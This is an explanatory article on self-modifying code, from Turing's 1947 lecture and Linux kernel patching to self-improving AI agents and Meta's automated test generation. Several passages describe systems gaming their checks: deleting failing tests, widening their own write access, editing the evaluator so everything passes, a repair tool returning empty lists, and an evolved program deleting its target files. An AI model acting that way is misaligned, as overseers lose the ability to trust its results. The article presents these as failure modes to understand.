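# Self-modifying code in AI systems, and whether an AI could alter its own core rules

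## What self-modifying code is, and what counts as a core rule

Self-modifying code is code that changes its own instructions. In the strict sense, a program does this while it runs, either by overwriting instructions already in memory or by generating new ones and running them. Programmers once used the technique to save scarce memory, and operating systems still use it to patch programs without stopping them. Writers on AI now also apply the idea to a system that produces its own next version.

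Self-modifying code, in the strict sense, changes its own instructions while it runs. A program that sorts lists of numbers from smallest to largest, for example, might contain a comparison followed by "jump if less" in its machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. Halfway through a run, the program could overwrite that instruction with "jump if greater", and it would sort the next list from largest to smallest. The program could instead write a faster sorting routine to a second file, start that file and shut itself down. None of its instructions would change while it ran, but code it wrote would sort the next list. AI agents that edit their own program mostly work in this second way.

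### Why a computer can rewrite its program

A program can't modify itself if it is set in the machine's wiring. Operators programmed the British Colossus (1943) and the first form of the American ENIAC (1945) by setting switches and plugs, which a running calculation could not change. A stored-program computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers, so an operation that can change data can also change instructions.

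In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, included in *The Essential Turing* (ed. Jack Copeland, 2004), Alan Turing described a program that changes one of its own instructions to end a loop. He was speaking to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was then designing. The program finds the reciprocal of a number a by starting from a guess u and repeatedly replacing it with u + u(1 − au). Each pass squares the error 1 − au, so a reasonable first guess approaches 1/a quickly. To end the loop, Turing proposed computing a quantity that is 0 until the size of 1 − au drops below 2⁻³¹, and 1 once it does, and adding that quantity to the instruction where the program either repeats or exits. Adding 0 leaves the instruction unchanged, so the loop repeats, while adding 1 turns it into a different instruction that exits the loop.

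Later in the lecture, Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instruction tables (his term for programs) until nobody would recognise them. It might still produce "results of the type desired when the machine was first set up", only more efficiently. He wanted a machine that learns from experience, and he thought that letting it alter its own instructions supplied the mechanism, though this "of course does not get us very far". *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the remark as an epigraph but leaves out that qualification. The qualification matters because a computer can overwrite any instruction with any other, and almost all such changes would ruin the program. The hard part is picking the few worth keeping. In Turing's example, the desired type of result also stays the same while the tables change.

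### The layers of a present AI system

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) gives a working definition of the wider sense, which it calls "recursive self-design". An AI-driven process proposes changes to the mechanisms that shape the system's later behaviour, and the versions that survive can be starting points for further rounds. Random mutation alone does not qualify, nor does a patch written by a person. A system can meet the definition without changing the numbers inside its neural network.

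Most of the systems in question are agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a language model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is only called once. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the trained model and the scaffold, the ordinary program around it. Other researchers call the scaffold a harness. Prompts and memory are also part of the scaffold, but they have their own row below because changing them means editing text and records rather than program code.

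| Layer | What it holds | A change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code | The processor instructions of a running program | The program overwrites an instruction in memory |
| Scaffold code | The control loop and the tools around the model | An agent edits the source file that runs its tool calls |
| Prompts and memory | Standing instructions and saved notes that the scaffold passes to the model | An agent rewrites its instructions or stores a lesson from a failed task |
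| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour | Further training, or direct overwriting, alters the numbers |
| Training procedure | The data, scoring and update steps that produce the weights | A system writes its own training examples or changes how training scores an answer |
| Tests and permissions | Whatever settles which changes stand, and which files the system may write to | A system deletes a failing test or widens its own write access |

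Mistakes are easier to undo in some layers than in others. A scaffold edit is usually quick to make and reverse, as Ren and colleagues observe, whereas a change to the weights takes longer and lasts, and its benefits extend across many tasks. This is one practical reason to work with a frozen model, whose weights stay constant while the scaffold around it changes.

A system can also change a great deal without changing how it learns. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its play based on its results, but its learning algorithm stayed as Samuel had written it. Ren and colleagues therefore class it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one. The same reasoning applies to a modern neural network in ordinary training, where each step changes the weights but leaves the training procedure the same.

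### Goal, improvement procedure, acceptance rule

A system's core rules are the parts that define its goal, its improvement procedure and its acceptance rule. The improvement procedure is how the system proposes and makes changes to itself. The acceptance rule determines which of those changes are kept, based on, for example, a test result, a score, a proof or a person's approval.

For the sorting program, the goal might be to return any list in ascending order as fast as possible. Its improvement procedure might be to write a candidate routine, run it on 1,000 random lists and record the time. Its acceptance rule might be to keep the candidate if every output passes a check and the total time falls. The sorting routine is not a core rule, although it does all the work a user sees. The program could replace it repeatedly without changing its core rules.

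Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put this loop into a formula. Write $A_t$ for the whole system, model and harness together, in round t. Then

$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

where P builds a candidate from the current system, F tries the candidate out and returns it with feedback, and R determines what the next round starts from. P belongs to the improvement procedure, F is the work of the evaluator (the program that runs a proposed change and gives it a score), and R applies the acceptance rule. An edit to F can amount to an edit of the acceptance rule even if R stays word for word the same. If the evaluator returns full marks for everything, a rule that keeps whatever scores full marks keeps everything.

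Nine design settings govern the loop, including the acceptance criterion. In the formula's full form these settings carry no round number, so the criterion is the same in round 100 as in round 1. The improvement procedure is less protected from change, because P uses the current system's own resources. Zhou and colleagues point out that a retained change to the code or instructions that produce updates also changes how later candidates are produced. The goal has no separate symbol and enters only through the feedback. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their classification, which takes the objective as given and has no place to record whether the current criterion is still the right one.

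Existing systems differ in how much they can modify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) orders them from systems that improve their outputs under a fixed loop, to systems that modify the agent, to systems that modify the process that produces later modifications. The rules for accepting a change vary much less. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the methods it compares accept a rewrite either because the model itself judges it useful or because one overall score went up. The paper argues that a single score cannot show which part of the agent caused a failure. Its own system, Recuris, has a stricter rule, accepting a patch only if it fixes the tasks that prompted it without worsening results on a held-out set. Recuris keeps both the model and the improvement procedure fixed.

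### Ability, access and benefit

"Could an AI change its own core rules?" combines three questions with different answers: whether the system can technically produce and install the change, whether anyone has given it permission to write to where the rule is stored, and whether the change would improve the system.

Suppose the sorting program's check is in a separate file. A program that can write files has the ability to rewrite it. If the operator makes the file read-only, or runs the check on another machine, the program loses access but keeps that ability. Operating systems have long protected machine code in the same way, by marking the memory that holds a program's instructions as unwritable, although the processor is capable of overwriting it. Even if the program has both ability and access, replacing the check with an empty file would not make it sort lists any faster.

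Whether an AI system benefits from modifying its own code can depend on how capable its underlying model is. A system called STOP has an improver, a short program that uses a language model to optimise other programs against a scoring function. STOP then gives the improver its own code to optimise, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Dalek* (2026), summarising the experiment, reports that average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model. Similarly, when Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of one model family the same tools for editing their own weights, only the largest improved itself.

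*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a system that acts better from a procedure that teaches better. Let J measure performance. A changed learner L′ acts better than the original L if J(L′) > J(L). To compare a new improvement procedure P′ with an old one P, the paper applies each to the same starting learner L₀ with matched resources. The new procedure is better if it produces a better learner, that is, if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). In the sorting program, a faster routine is an improvement of the first kind. A new way of writing routines is an improvement of the second kind only if it starts from the original code and produces a faster routine than the old way does in the same number of trials. Without the common starting point, the new procedure would get credit for work the old one had already done.

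This test is demanding, and the evidence so far gives no reason to assume that systems will pass it. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues in which automatically rewriting the harness did not consistently beat simply using more computation on each answer, given equal budgets. The gains carried over only weakly to held-out problems.

### Changing a known rule and making a new one

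A rule is well understood, as the term is used here, if someone has already specified its correct behaviour, so that a changed version can be checked against the specification. Sorting is a clear example. The output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the items that went in, and a short program can test both conditions on any list. A sorting program can therefore replace insertion sort, which takes about 250,000 comparisons on a shuffled list of 1,000 items, with merge sort, which takes fewer than 10,000, and immediately check whether the change broke anything. The same check works even if the new routine is one that no human has thought of, because the correct output is the same as before.

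The check has to state the whole specification. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, describes a real case in which it did not. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, on a faulty sorting routine. The tests measured only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A check that all the original items were still there would have caught this. Engineers can look for such gaps by planting faults in a program and seeing whether the tests detect them, a method called mutation testing.

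A good specification can also have gaps. The two conditions above allow two records with the same date to come out in either order. If that order changes, another program that relied on the old order would fail even though every test had passed.

Suppose the program now has to sort repair requests for a block of flats and invent a rule for which ones matter most. It gives each request an importance score and sorts by the score. The old check still passes, but it would also pass if the scores were random numbers, because it can only establish that the list follows the scores. The specification doesn't cover whether a leaking pipe should come before a broken lift. Somebody has to supply a test oracle, which is a source of right answers. This could be the caretaker's ranking or records of the damage that followed late repairs. Either would take time to collect, and two caretakers might disagree.

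Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can steer self-improvement from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and they find that demonstrated gains follow the same order. Training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, but degrades elsewhere. They also cite a result by Huang and colleagues that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. A model's opinion of its new importance rule is therefore weak evidence for the rule. Even a perfect verifier would not help decide what to evaluate in the first place, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The task of sorting requests by date gives no reason to rank them by importance rather than by cost or location.

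Finally, the program could be given write access to the check. Some edits would be improvements, such as adding the condition about missing items, and the importance rule needs a new check of some kind. But deleting the comparison would let every future candidate through, and within the loop both edits can register as success, since more candidates pass or the score goes up. In another experiment in the *Digital Evolution* collection, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files, and one evolved program deleted the target files. The researchers could deal with cases like these because they still controlled the scoring. They rewrote it or ruled out certain behaviours, and eventually got programs that worked.

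Chen and colleagues divide their survey mainly into "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and "open-ended" self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanism for improvement. Nearly all of their 1,250 papers belong to the bounded kind, and there is little work on systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. The count covers only published research, and they warn that outsiders can see the leading AI companies' internal work only as far as the companies publish it.

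## Programs that are rewritten while they run

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, overwrites parts of its own machine code while it runs. Web browsers and AI libraries also generate new machine code as they run. This is self-modifying code in the strict sense, and it happens constantly without anyone approving each change.

### Switching a feature by overwriting one instruction

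Linux contains many tracepoints, places where the kernel can record what it is doing to help engineers diagnose problems. Nearly all of them are off at any given time. The obvious way to build one is to store a variable that is 0 or 1 and test it whenever execution reaches the tracepoint. Each test takes very little time, but kernel code runs extremely often. Eric Dumazet (2025), in a patch to the kernel's code-patching routines, mentions that small add-on programs inside the kernel can run 50 million times a second on a busy server.

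*Static Keys*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how static keys remove the test. The compiler moves the rarely used code out of the main path and leaves a 5-byte placeholder where the test would have been. While the feature is off, the placeholder is a no-op, an instruction that does nothing. To turn the feature on, the kernel overwrites the no-op with a jump to the rarely used code, which ends with a jump back. To turn it off, the kernel writes the no-op again. This makes switching slow, but it adds almost no delay to the main path while the feature is off.

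The documentation gives the example of a kernel function that looks up the process that started the current one. Adding an optional log message with an ordinary test takes three instructions and 10 bytes on the main path, while a static key takes 5 bytes. With padding included, using the static key shrinks the whole function from 80 bytes to 64. In a benchmark of the kernel's scheduler, the processor made 12% fewer wrong guesses about which way a branch would go with static keys, used 2.8% fewer cycles and finished in 1.4% less time. These figures come from a 2012 kernel, so the savings on current hardware could differ.

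Switching a static key too often slows the system more than the key speeds it up. A comment in Android's copy of the kernel's *jump label* source file warns that frequent code changes slow the system significantly, and recommends a delay before switching off any feature that users can control directly. If the processor or compiler doesn't support static keys, the kernel uses the ordinary test instead, so every static key has an ordinary equivalent that must give the same behaviour.

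The kernel can change very little here. Developers wrote the code on both sides of the branch, and the kernel only switches between two prepared instructions at the branch point.

### Changing an instruction that another processor may be running

A modern computer has several processors, and all of them may be running the same kernel code. If one processor replaces a 5-byte instruction while another is reading it, the second could pick up some old bytes and some new ones. Together these might form an instruction that nobody wrote. The kernel source that Android publishes avoids this on Intel and AMD processors in three steps:

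1. The kernel overwrites the first byte with a breakpoint, a one-byte instruction that interrupts any processor that reaches it. It then makes all processors synchronise, so that none is still working from the old byte.
2. It writes the other four bytes, which no processor will now run, and synchronises again.
3. It replaces the breakpoint with the first byte of the new instruction and synchronises a last time.

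A processor that hits the breakpoint in the meantime doesn't have to wait, because the breakpoint handler looks up the address in a list of changes in progress and does what the new instruction would have done, such as continuing from the jump's destination. Since the handler has to imitate the new instruction, the kernel accepts only a few kinds here, mainly jumps, calls, returns and no-ops, and deliberately crashes if it gets anything else. It also compares the memory with the intended bytes after each write and crashes if they differ. Developers keep the kernel's tracing tools out of the handler, because a breakpoint there could trap the processor in a loop.

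The order of the steps matters. In January 2025 a developer suggested merging the first two, but Steven Rostedt (2025) replied on the kernel mailing list that he doubted it would work. If the five bytes straddle two cache lines (the blocks in which a processor fetches memory), another processor could read the first part without the breakpoint and the second part with the update, and crash. Rostedt also recalled that the kernel adopted the procedure before Intel had fully approved it, when Intel's engineers had hinted that it should work but would not officially say so for a few years.

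The patching code can also have faults. In June 2025 the kernel's maintainers merged an urgent one-line fix by Masami Hiramatsu (2025) for a failure in breakpoint handling. The fault was in how the kernel installed a change, not in what the changed instruction was meant to do.

### Memory that is writable or executable, but not both

Storing code and data in the same memory makes self-modification possible, but it also helps attackers run their own code. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name and fails to check the length. An attacker sends a longer "name" that contains machine code and arranges for the program to jump to it. If the memory holding the name is executable, the attacker's code runs. Operating systems therefore try to prevent any region of memory from being writable and executable at the same time, a policy known as W^X ("write xor execute"). Malware also rewrites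 itself, usually so that virus scanners won't recognise the next copy.

This policy also covers the kernel's own instructions, so the kernel needs a way around it to patch them. According to comments in the Android source, the kernel creates a temporary second address for the same memory and makes that address writable, while the normal address stays unwritable. Only the processor doing the patching can use the second address, and it ignores interrupts until the write is done. The kernel then removes the second address.

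Under the earlier distinction between ability and access, the kernel has access because it controls memory permissions. An ordinary program has to request permission changes from the operating system. Programs that generate machine code do this routinely, typically by writing the code to memory first and then requesting that the memory be made executable.

### Compiling a program while it runs

Languages such as Python and JavaScript traditionally run through an interpreter, a program that reads each instruction and carries it out. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler instead translates parts of a program into machine code while it is running. Magnus Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010) traces the idea to John McCarthy's 1960 paper on the language Lisp.

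When a loop contains the line "total = total + price", the interpreter has to check on every pass whether the two values are whole numbers, fractions or pieces of text, because "+" does something different for each. A typical JIT compiler counts how often the line runs and records which kinds of value turn up. After a few thousand passes with only whole numbers, it assumes that the pattern will continue and emits machine code that only adds whole numbers. It places a guard before that code, which is a quick check that both values are whole numbers. If a price arrives as text, the guard fails and execution returns to the interpreter, which handles the line as before, so the wrong assumption slows the program but doesn't change the result.

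Many JIT compilers put new code in fresh memory and leave the old instructions unchanged. One of Myreen's two compilers also overwrites code it produced earlier. At each branch, it places a call to its own code generator. When the program first takes that branch, the generator translates the instructions the branch leads to and replaces the call with a direct jump to them. Branches that the program never takes keep their calls. Two runs of the same program on different inputs can therefore end with different machine code in memory.

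AI software uses the same technique. PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training neural networks. Its compiler, torch.compile, speeds up functions that a developer has marked. The compiler's front end, Dynamo, reads a Python function and collects the mathematical operations into a graph. A second stage, TorchInductor, then turns the graph into code for graphics processors or ordinary processors. Most of the guards check tensors, the grids of numbers that a neural network works on. In an example from PyTorch's guide, a function adds 1 to every number in a 3 × 3 tensor. The compiled version has guards for the tensor's shape, the type of number in it and the device that holds it. If the function receives a tensor of another shape, the guard fails and PyTorch compiles the function again.

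According to PyTorch's documentation, when Dynamo comes across Python code it can't put into a graph, it compiles what it has so far, runs the difficult part in the ordinary Python interpreter and then resumes. Slides from the 2026 Open Source Summit contrast this with similar tools, which crash on unknown code.

Compilation changes how fast a model runs but not its weights. Its outputs should also stay the same, apart from rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A compiler that reorders or combines operations can introduce similarly small differences, which might occasionally change which word a language model picks when two are almost equally likely. Engineers who compare the compiled model with the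 original therefore have to allow a small tolerance. Using torch.compile doesn't train the model or change its goal or training procedure.

### Proving that a program which rewrites itself is correct

Could someone prove that such a program works, rather than just testing it? The usual starting point is Hoare logic, which makes statements of the form

$$\{p\}\; c\; \{q\}$$

This means that if condition p holds before code c runs, condition q holds afterwards. For the sorting program from the previous section, p might be "the list contains these 1,000 items" and q "the list contains the same items in ascending order". Standard versions of the logic assume that c doesn't change while it runs. If the program swaps "jump if less" for "jump if greater" halfway through, the proof no longer applies to the code that is running.

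Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped that assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). They treated instructions as data in memory, so a condition in a proof can specify which instructions are there. An address may hold any of several blocks of code, and the proof must show that the right one is present whenever execution starts there. In the sorting program, one block would contain "jump if less" and the other "jump if greater". Someone would prove a statement about each block, then prove that the overwriting step replaces the first with the second. To keep the proofs manageable, they used separation logic, which lets a proof about one part of memory ignore what the program does elsewhere.

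They proved the method sound in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then used it to verify many small programs. Myreen describes these as examples for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors. Some of them generate code as they run, but none is a complete JIT compiler. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) points out that a person also had to annotate each program with its invariants, the conditions that remain true as it runs. This was feasible because the programs were small and their programmers knew what each rewrite was for.

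Myreen identifies two further limits of the 2007 method. It ignores the instruction cache, a fast store of recently fetched instructions that can be out of date just after a program changes them. It also proves only partial correctness, which means that the result is right if the program finishes. It doesn't prove that the program will finish.

Myreen's proof covers both points for a compiler whose input language has only eight instructions, each defined exactly by what it does to a stack of numbers. The theorem is roughly that, for every program in this language, if the program finishes and turns stack S into stack S′, the compiler will produce and run machine code that does the same, provided there is enough memory. The proof took 1,231 lines for the compiler that generates all its code at the start, and 2,550 for the one that also overwrites its own calls. On one test, finding a greatest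 common divisor, the simpler compiler took 0.128 seconds, about the same as an optimised C program.

Progress since then has been slow. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser, itself proved correct, and reports running it on several of Cai and colleagues' programs. The analyser works automatically but proves memory safety, which is weaker than full correctness. In *Smocq*, Ilan Buzzetti (2026) still finds few ways to prove self-modifying programs safe. He verifies a toy program in detail and only sketches a proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that updates another one without stopping it. For software the size of Linux, engineers rely mostly on review, testing and checks like the byte comparison above.

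### Why the old code is enough

Overwriting instructions gives a program no new powers of computation. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* cites an earlier proof that any self-modifying program can be rewritten as one that doesn't change its own instructions. That version might be larger or slower, but it would do the same job. This is why engineers can automate the changes in Linux and PyTorch. A static key must behave like the ordinary test it replaces, and a compiled program must behave like the interpreted one. In the terms used earlier, the rules are well understood and the old code serves as the test oracle. An engineer who doubts the new version can run both versions on the same inputs, which software can generate, and compare the results. A proof only has to establish that the behaviour is the same, whereas a Gödel machine's proof has to establish that the change is beneficial.

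A correct JIT compiler also preserves the old code's mistakes. If a shop's program adds sales tax twice, the compiled version will run faster but still add it twice. Fixing the error requires deliberately changing what the program does. Comparing the old and new programs would then flag the correction along with any accidental changes, and someone would have to decide which differences to keep.

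## How Meta generates tests to check changed code

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published several systems that write tests automatically and one that writes repairs. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's main code repository receives well over 100,000 changes a week. Many of these changes, unlike those a compiler makes, are meant to alter what the software does, so Meta has to tell mistakes from intended changes.

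### The checks, in order

Suppose a program proposes a change to a phone app. A large software company might put the change through these checks:

1. Build: the compiler turns the changed code into an app that can run. Code that refers to a missing file fails here.
2. Static analysis: a tool reads the code without running it and looks for known kinds of mistake, such as using a value that may not exist. Meta has a tool called Infer for this.
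3. Existing regression tests: the company runs the tests it already has, to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working.
4. Newly generated tests: another program writes tests for code that the existing ones don't check well.
5. Human review: an engineer reads the change and accepts or rejects it.
6. Staged release: the company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for crashes before giving it to everyone.
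7. Rollback: if something goes wrong, the company restores the previous version.

The last two steps limit the damage from mistakes that the earlier steps miss. Rollback restores the previous code but can't undo everything the faulty version did, such as showing a private photo to strangers.

An early Meta system took machine-written changes through much of this sequence. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, from 2018, describes the two tools. Sapienz ran the company's Android apps and looked for crashes. Sapienz and Infer then traced each crash to a particular piece of code, and SapFix tried to repair that code. If a crash happened very often, SapFix undid all or part of the change that had caused it. For more complex crashes, it used templates taken from engineers' past fixes. If no template fitted, it made small changes to the statement that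 crashed until it found a possible fix.

SapFix usually produced several candidate patches for each crash. It checked whether each one compiled, stopped the crash and avoided causing new ones, using both the developers' own tests and tests from Sapienz. It did all this away from the main code. SapFix then sent a patch to an engineer, and could add it to the main code only if the engineer approved.

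Facebook reported that developers fixed about three quarters of the problems Sapienz found, but this figure measures how useful the crash reports were, not how good the repairs were. Alshahwan and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 50% for Meta's earlier attempts at automatic repair.

SapFix's automatic checks dealt mostly with crashes, so they could miss a patch that broke a feature. If an app crashes when someone taps "share", for example, a patch that makes the button do nothing stops the crash and causes no new ones. It would pass unless one of the developers' tests used the button or the reviewer noticed.

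### Where a test gets the right answer

A test runs code and compares the result with an expected one, which comes from a test oracle. Checking for crashes is the easiest oracle to automate, because almost no program is supposed to crash. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this the implicit oracle and point out that it can find only a narrow class of faults. For example, it would miss a bug that makes an app send a message to the wrong person without crashing.

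They define an oracle by whether a test t ought to pass or fail on a version R of the code. A test can then be wrong in two ways:

$$\text{accepting wrong code:}\quad \mathrm{Passes}_R(t)\ \land\ \mathrm{Oracle}_R(t)=\text{fail}$$

$$\text{rejecting right code:}\quad \mathrm{Fails}_R(t)\ \land\ \mathrm{Oracle}_R(t)=\text{pass}$$

Engineers call the first a false negative and the second a false positive. The definition assumes that people agree on what the code should do. Harman and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree, and for practical purposes they let whoever wrote the change decide.

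Generated tests come in four main kinds:

| Kind of test | Where the right answer comes from | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | What the current code does | Whether the current code is right |
| Old version against new | What the code did before one particular change | Whether somebody wanted the difference |
| Stated property | A condition that every output must meet | Whether the condition is right and complete |
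| Mutation-guided | What the current code does, on inputs that expose a planted fault | Whether the current code is right |

For the sorting program from earlier sections, a regression test might record that the current version turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and check that future versions do the same. An old-against-new test looks for a list that the program sorts differently after today's change. A property test can use any list, because it only checks that the output is in ascending order and contains the original items. A mutation-guided test might use a list with a repeated number because somebody planted a fault that drops repeats. The fault helps choose the list, but the correct output still comes from the existing program.

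Only the property test has an oracle that is independent of the code. It is also the only test that requires someone to write down what the code is for, which helps explain why automatic test generators have mostly relied on the code's existing behaviour.

### Filtering the tests a language model writes

Meta developed TestGen-LLM in 2023 to extend tests that engineers had already written for Instagram and Facebook. It generated new tests with two of Meta's own language models. It then discarded any test that didn't build, next any that failed at least once in five runs, and finally any that didn't increase coverage by running lines of code the existing tests had missed.

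The second filter throws away some useful information. A failing test may have found a real fault in the app, but Alshahwan and colleagues thought it more likely that the model had written the wrong expected answer into the test. TestGen-LLM had no oracle to tell these cases apart, so it discarded every failing test.

Meta tried TestGen-LLM on 86 test classes (groups of related tests) from two Instagram features. For 75% of the classes, the models wrote at least one new test that built. For 57%, they wrote one that also passed every time, and for 25%, one that increased coverage as well. During three events where engineers focused on testing, TestGen-LLM improved 196 of the 1,979 classes it was applied to, and engineers accepted 73% of its suggestions. Only about 4% of individual attempts produced a usable test, but a computer can discard the rest without taking up anyone's time.

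Coverage was an imperfect filter. One generated test ran code that no earlier test had reached, but the model had left a note where the comparison with an expected result should have been, so the test would have passed whatever the code returned. It got through all three filters, but an engineer rejected it.

### Planting faults to test the tests

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and adds one small fault to each. Engineers call these copies mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant.

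For example, an online shop might charge £4 for delivery on orders under £50 and deliver larger orders free. Its tests use two baskets, one worth £20 and one worth £80. A tool makes 20 copies of the shop's code and plants one fault in each. The tests catch 14 of the faults, or 70%. One fault they catch is charging £5 instead of £4, because the £20 basket then costs too much.

Four of the six surviving faults affect the £50 boundary. Three start free delivery at £49, £51 and £60 respectively, and the fourth changes "at least £50" to "more than £50". All four programs still charge delivery on the £20 basket and deliver the £80 basket free, so the existing tests can't detect them. Adding a basket worth exactly £50 catches three of the four, and adding one worth £49.99 catches the version that starts at £49. The tests now catch 18 of the 20 faults, or 90%.

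An engineer then looks at the last two copies. One adds up the prices in reverse order, which always gives the same total because the shop stores prices in whole pence. The other detects an empty basket by checking that the total is zero or less, rather than exactly zero. This changes nothing either, because prices are always above zero. Both copies are equivalent mutants, which differ from the original in their text but not in their behaviour, so no test could catch them. Once they are left out, the tests catch all 18 real faults.

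The shop could still be overcharging its customers. Suppose its website promises free delivery from £40, but whoever wrote the requirement typed £50 by mistake. A customer who spends £45 pays £4 for delivery that should be free, yet the program meets the requirement and passes every test. The planted faults don't reveal the mistake, because each one is a change to the £50 program. If an engineer notices the mistake and changes the threshold to £40, the £49.99 test will fail even though the program is now correct.

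### Planting faults with a language model

Traditional mutation tools plant faults by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that uses a language model to plant faults of a particular kind. Meta used it for privacy, but it can start from a written description of any concern.

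ACH gives the model a piece of an app's code (a class), its existing tests and a past change related to a privacy fault. The model then writes a new version of the code with a similar fault. ACH keeps this version only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, since that means the tests missed the fault. The model next judges whether the faulty version behaves differently from the original. If it does, the model writes new tests, and ACH keeps those that pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.

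The model wrote 31,677 faulty versions of code from 10,795 classes across seven Meta platforms. Of these, 9,095 built and passed the existing tests, and the model judged 4,660 to be really different from the original. ACH produced 571 new tests. TestGen-LLM's coverage filter would have discarded 277 of them, although each caught a fault that no existing test caught.

Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests in December 2024 and accepted 73%. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of theirs but WhatsApp's accepted only 56%, even though WhatsApp's engineers rated their tests at least as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have different standards for accepting a test. Reviewers thought only 36% of the tests were definitely or possibly related to privacy, and accepted many of the others because they covered unusual cases or untested code. Acceptance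 therefore shows that engineers found a test worth keeping, but doesn't measure how many privacy faults it will prevent.

The model sometimes added a comment describing a fault instead of changing the code, for example a comment saying that the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so these mutants were equivalent to the original code. But the model also had to judge whether each mutant was equivalent, and such comments could mislead it into treating the two versions as different. When Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand, they found that the model had identified only 47% of the equivalent ones. A simple program that removed added comments and discarded identical copies raised this to 96%.

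A wrong judgement here only wastes computing time. If two versions behave identically, no test can pass on one and reliably fail on the other. ACH checks this by running the code, so it will never produce a test from that pair, whatever the model's judgement was.

### Why these tests preserve old mistakes

TestGen-LLM and ACH both require a new test to pass on the current code. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap". Such tests can catch faults introduced by later changes, but not faults already in the code. If the current code is wrong, the tools discard a test that correctly fails on it and keep one that expects the wrong result.

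Their example is a small database of products, each with a list of suppliers. A new product has no suppliers yet, so its list should be empty. Suppose a fault sets it instead to None, which the programming language Python uses to mean "nothing here". A generated test checks the expression "not locs", where locs is the list. Python treats both an empty list and None as false, so the expression is true either way and the test passes. The test would catch a future change that mistakenly gave new products a supplier, but it misses the present fault. A better test checks separately that the value isn't None and that the list has length zero. This test fails on the faulty code, so a generator that keeps only passing tests would discard it.

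Meta addressed this by asking an engineer to confirm that each new test should pass, which makes the engineer part of the oracle. This check depends on the engineer knowing what the code should do and noticing that "not locs" covers two different cases.

The problem is greater for a new rule. In the earlier example, the new program sorted repair requests in a block of flats by importance instead of date. Tests generated from the old program would require the oldest request to come first, so they would fail whenever a recent gas leak moved above an old dripping tap. The company would have to delete or rewrite them. Tests generated from the new program would pass, but they would only record the order it produces. If it ranked dripping taps above gas leaks, the tests would fail when someone corrected the ranking.

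### Tests for one incoming change

A company can avoid part of the trap by generating tests when a change arrives and looking for ones that fail. Harman and colleagues call these just-in-time tests. They estimate that the first human response to a change typically takes about eight hours, which leaves a lot of computing time to find a fault before anyone looks at the code.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for changes to the code running on the company's servers. A program trained on past changes picks out the riskiest changes each day, and the system tests them overnight on spare computers. It looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Such a test is only a possible sign of a bug, because the change may have been meant to alter the behaviour being tested.

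The system searches for candidate tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the new version as a mutant of the old one and prompts a language model to write tests that distinguish them. In the other method, the model first uses the code and the title and summary of the change to infer what the engineer was trying to do. It then lists ways that attempt could go wrong, plants each fault in the old version, and writes tests that catch the planted faults. The system runs those tests on the real change.

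If an engineer adds gift wrapping to the shop's checkout, the model might suggest that the new code could mistakenly count the price of the wrapping towards the free-delivery threshold. It would add that fault to the old program and write a test with a basket just under £50. If the engineer had made the mistake, the test would fail on the new version.

Working out the intention nearly doubled the share of changes for which the system found a candidate, from 4.0% with the simpler method to 7.9%. When Becker and colleagues ran ACH on the old version without showing it the change, it produced a candidate for 1.6% of changes. Together, all the methods they compared generated 22,126 tests and produced 231 candidates.

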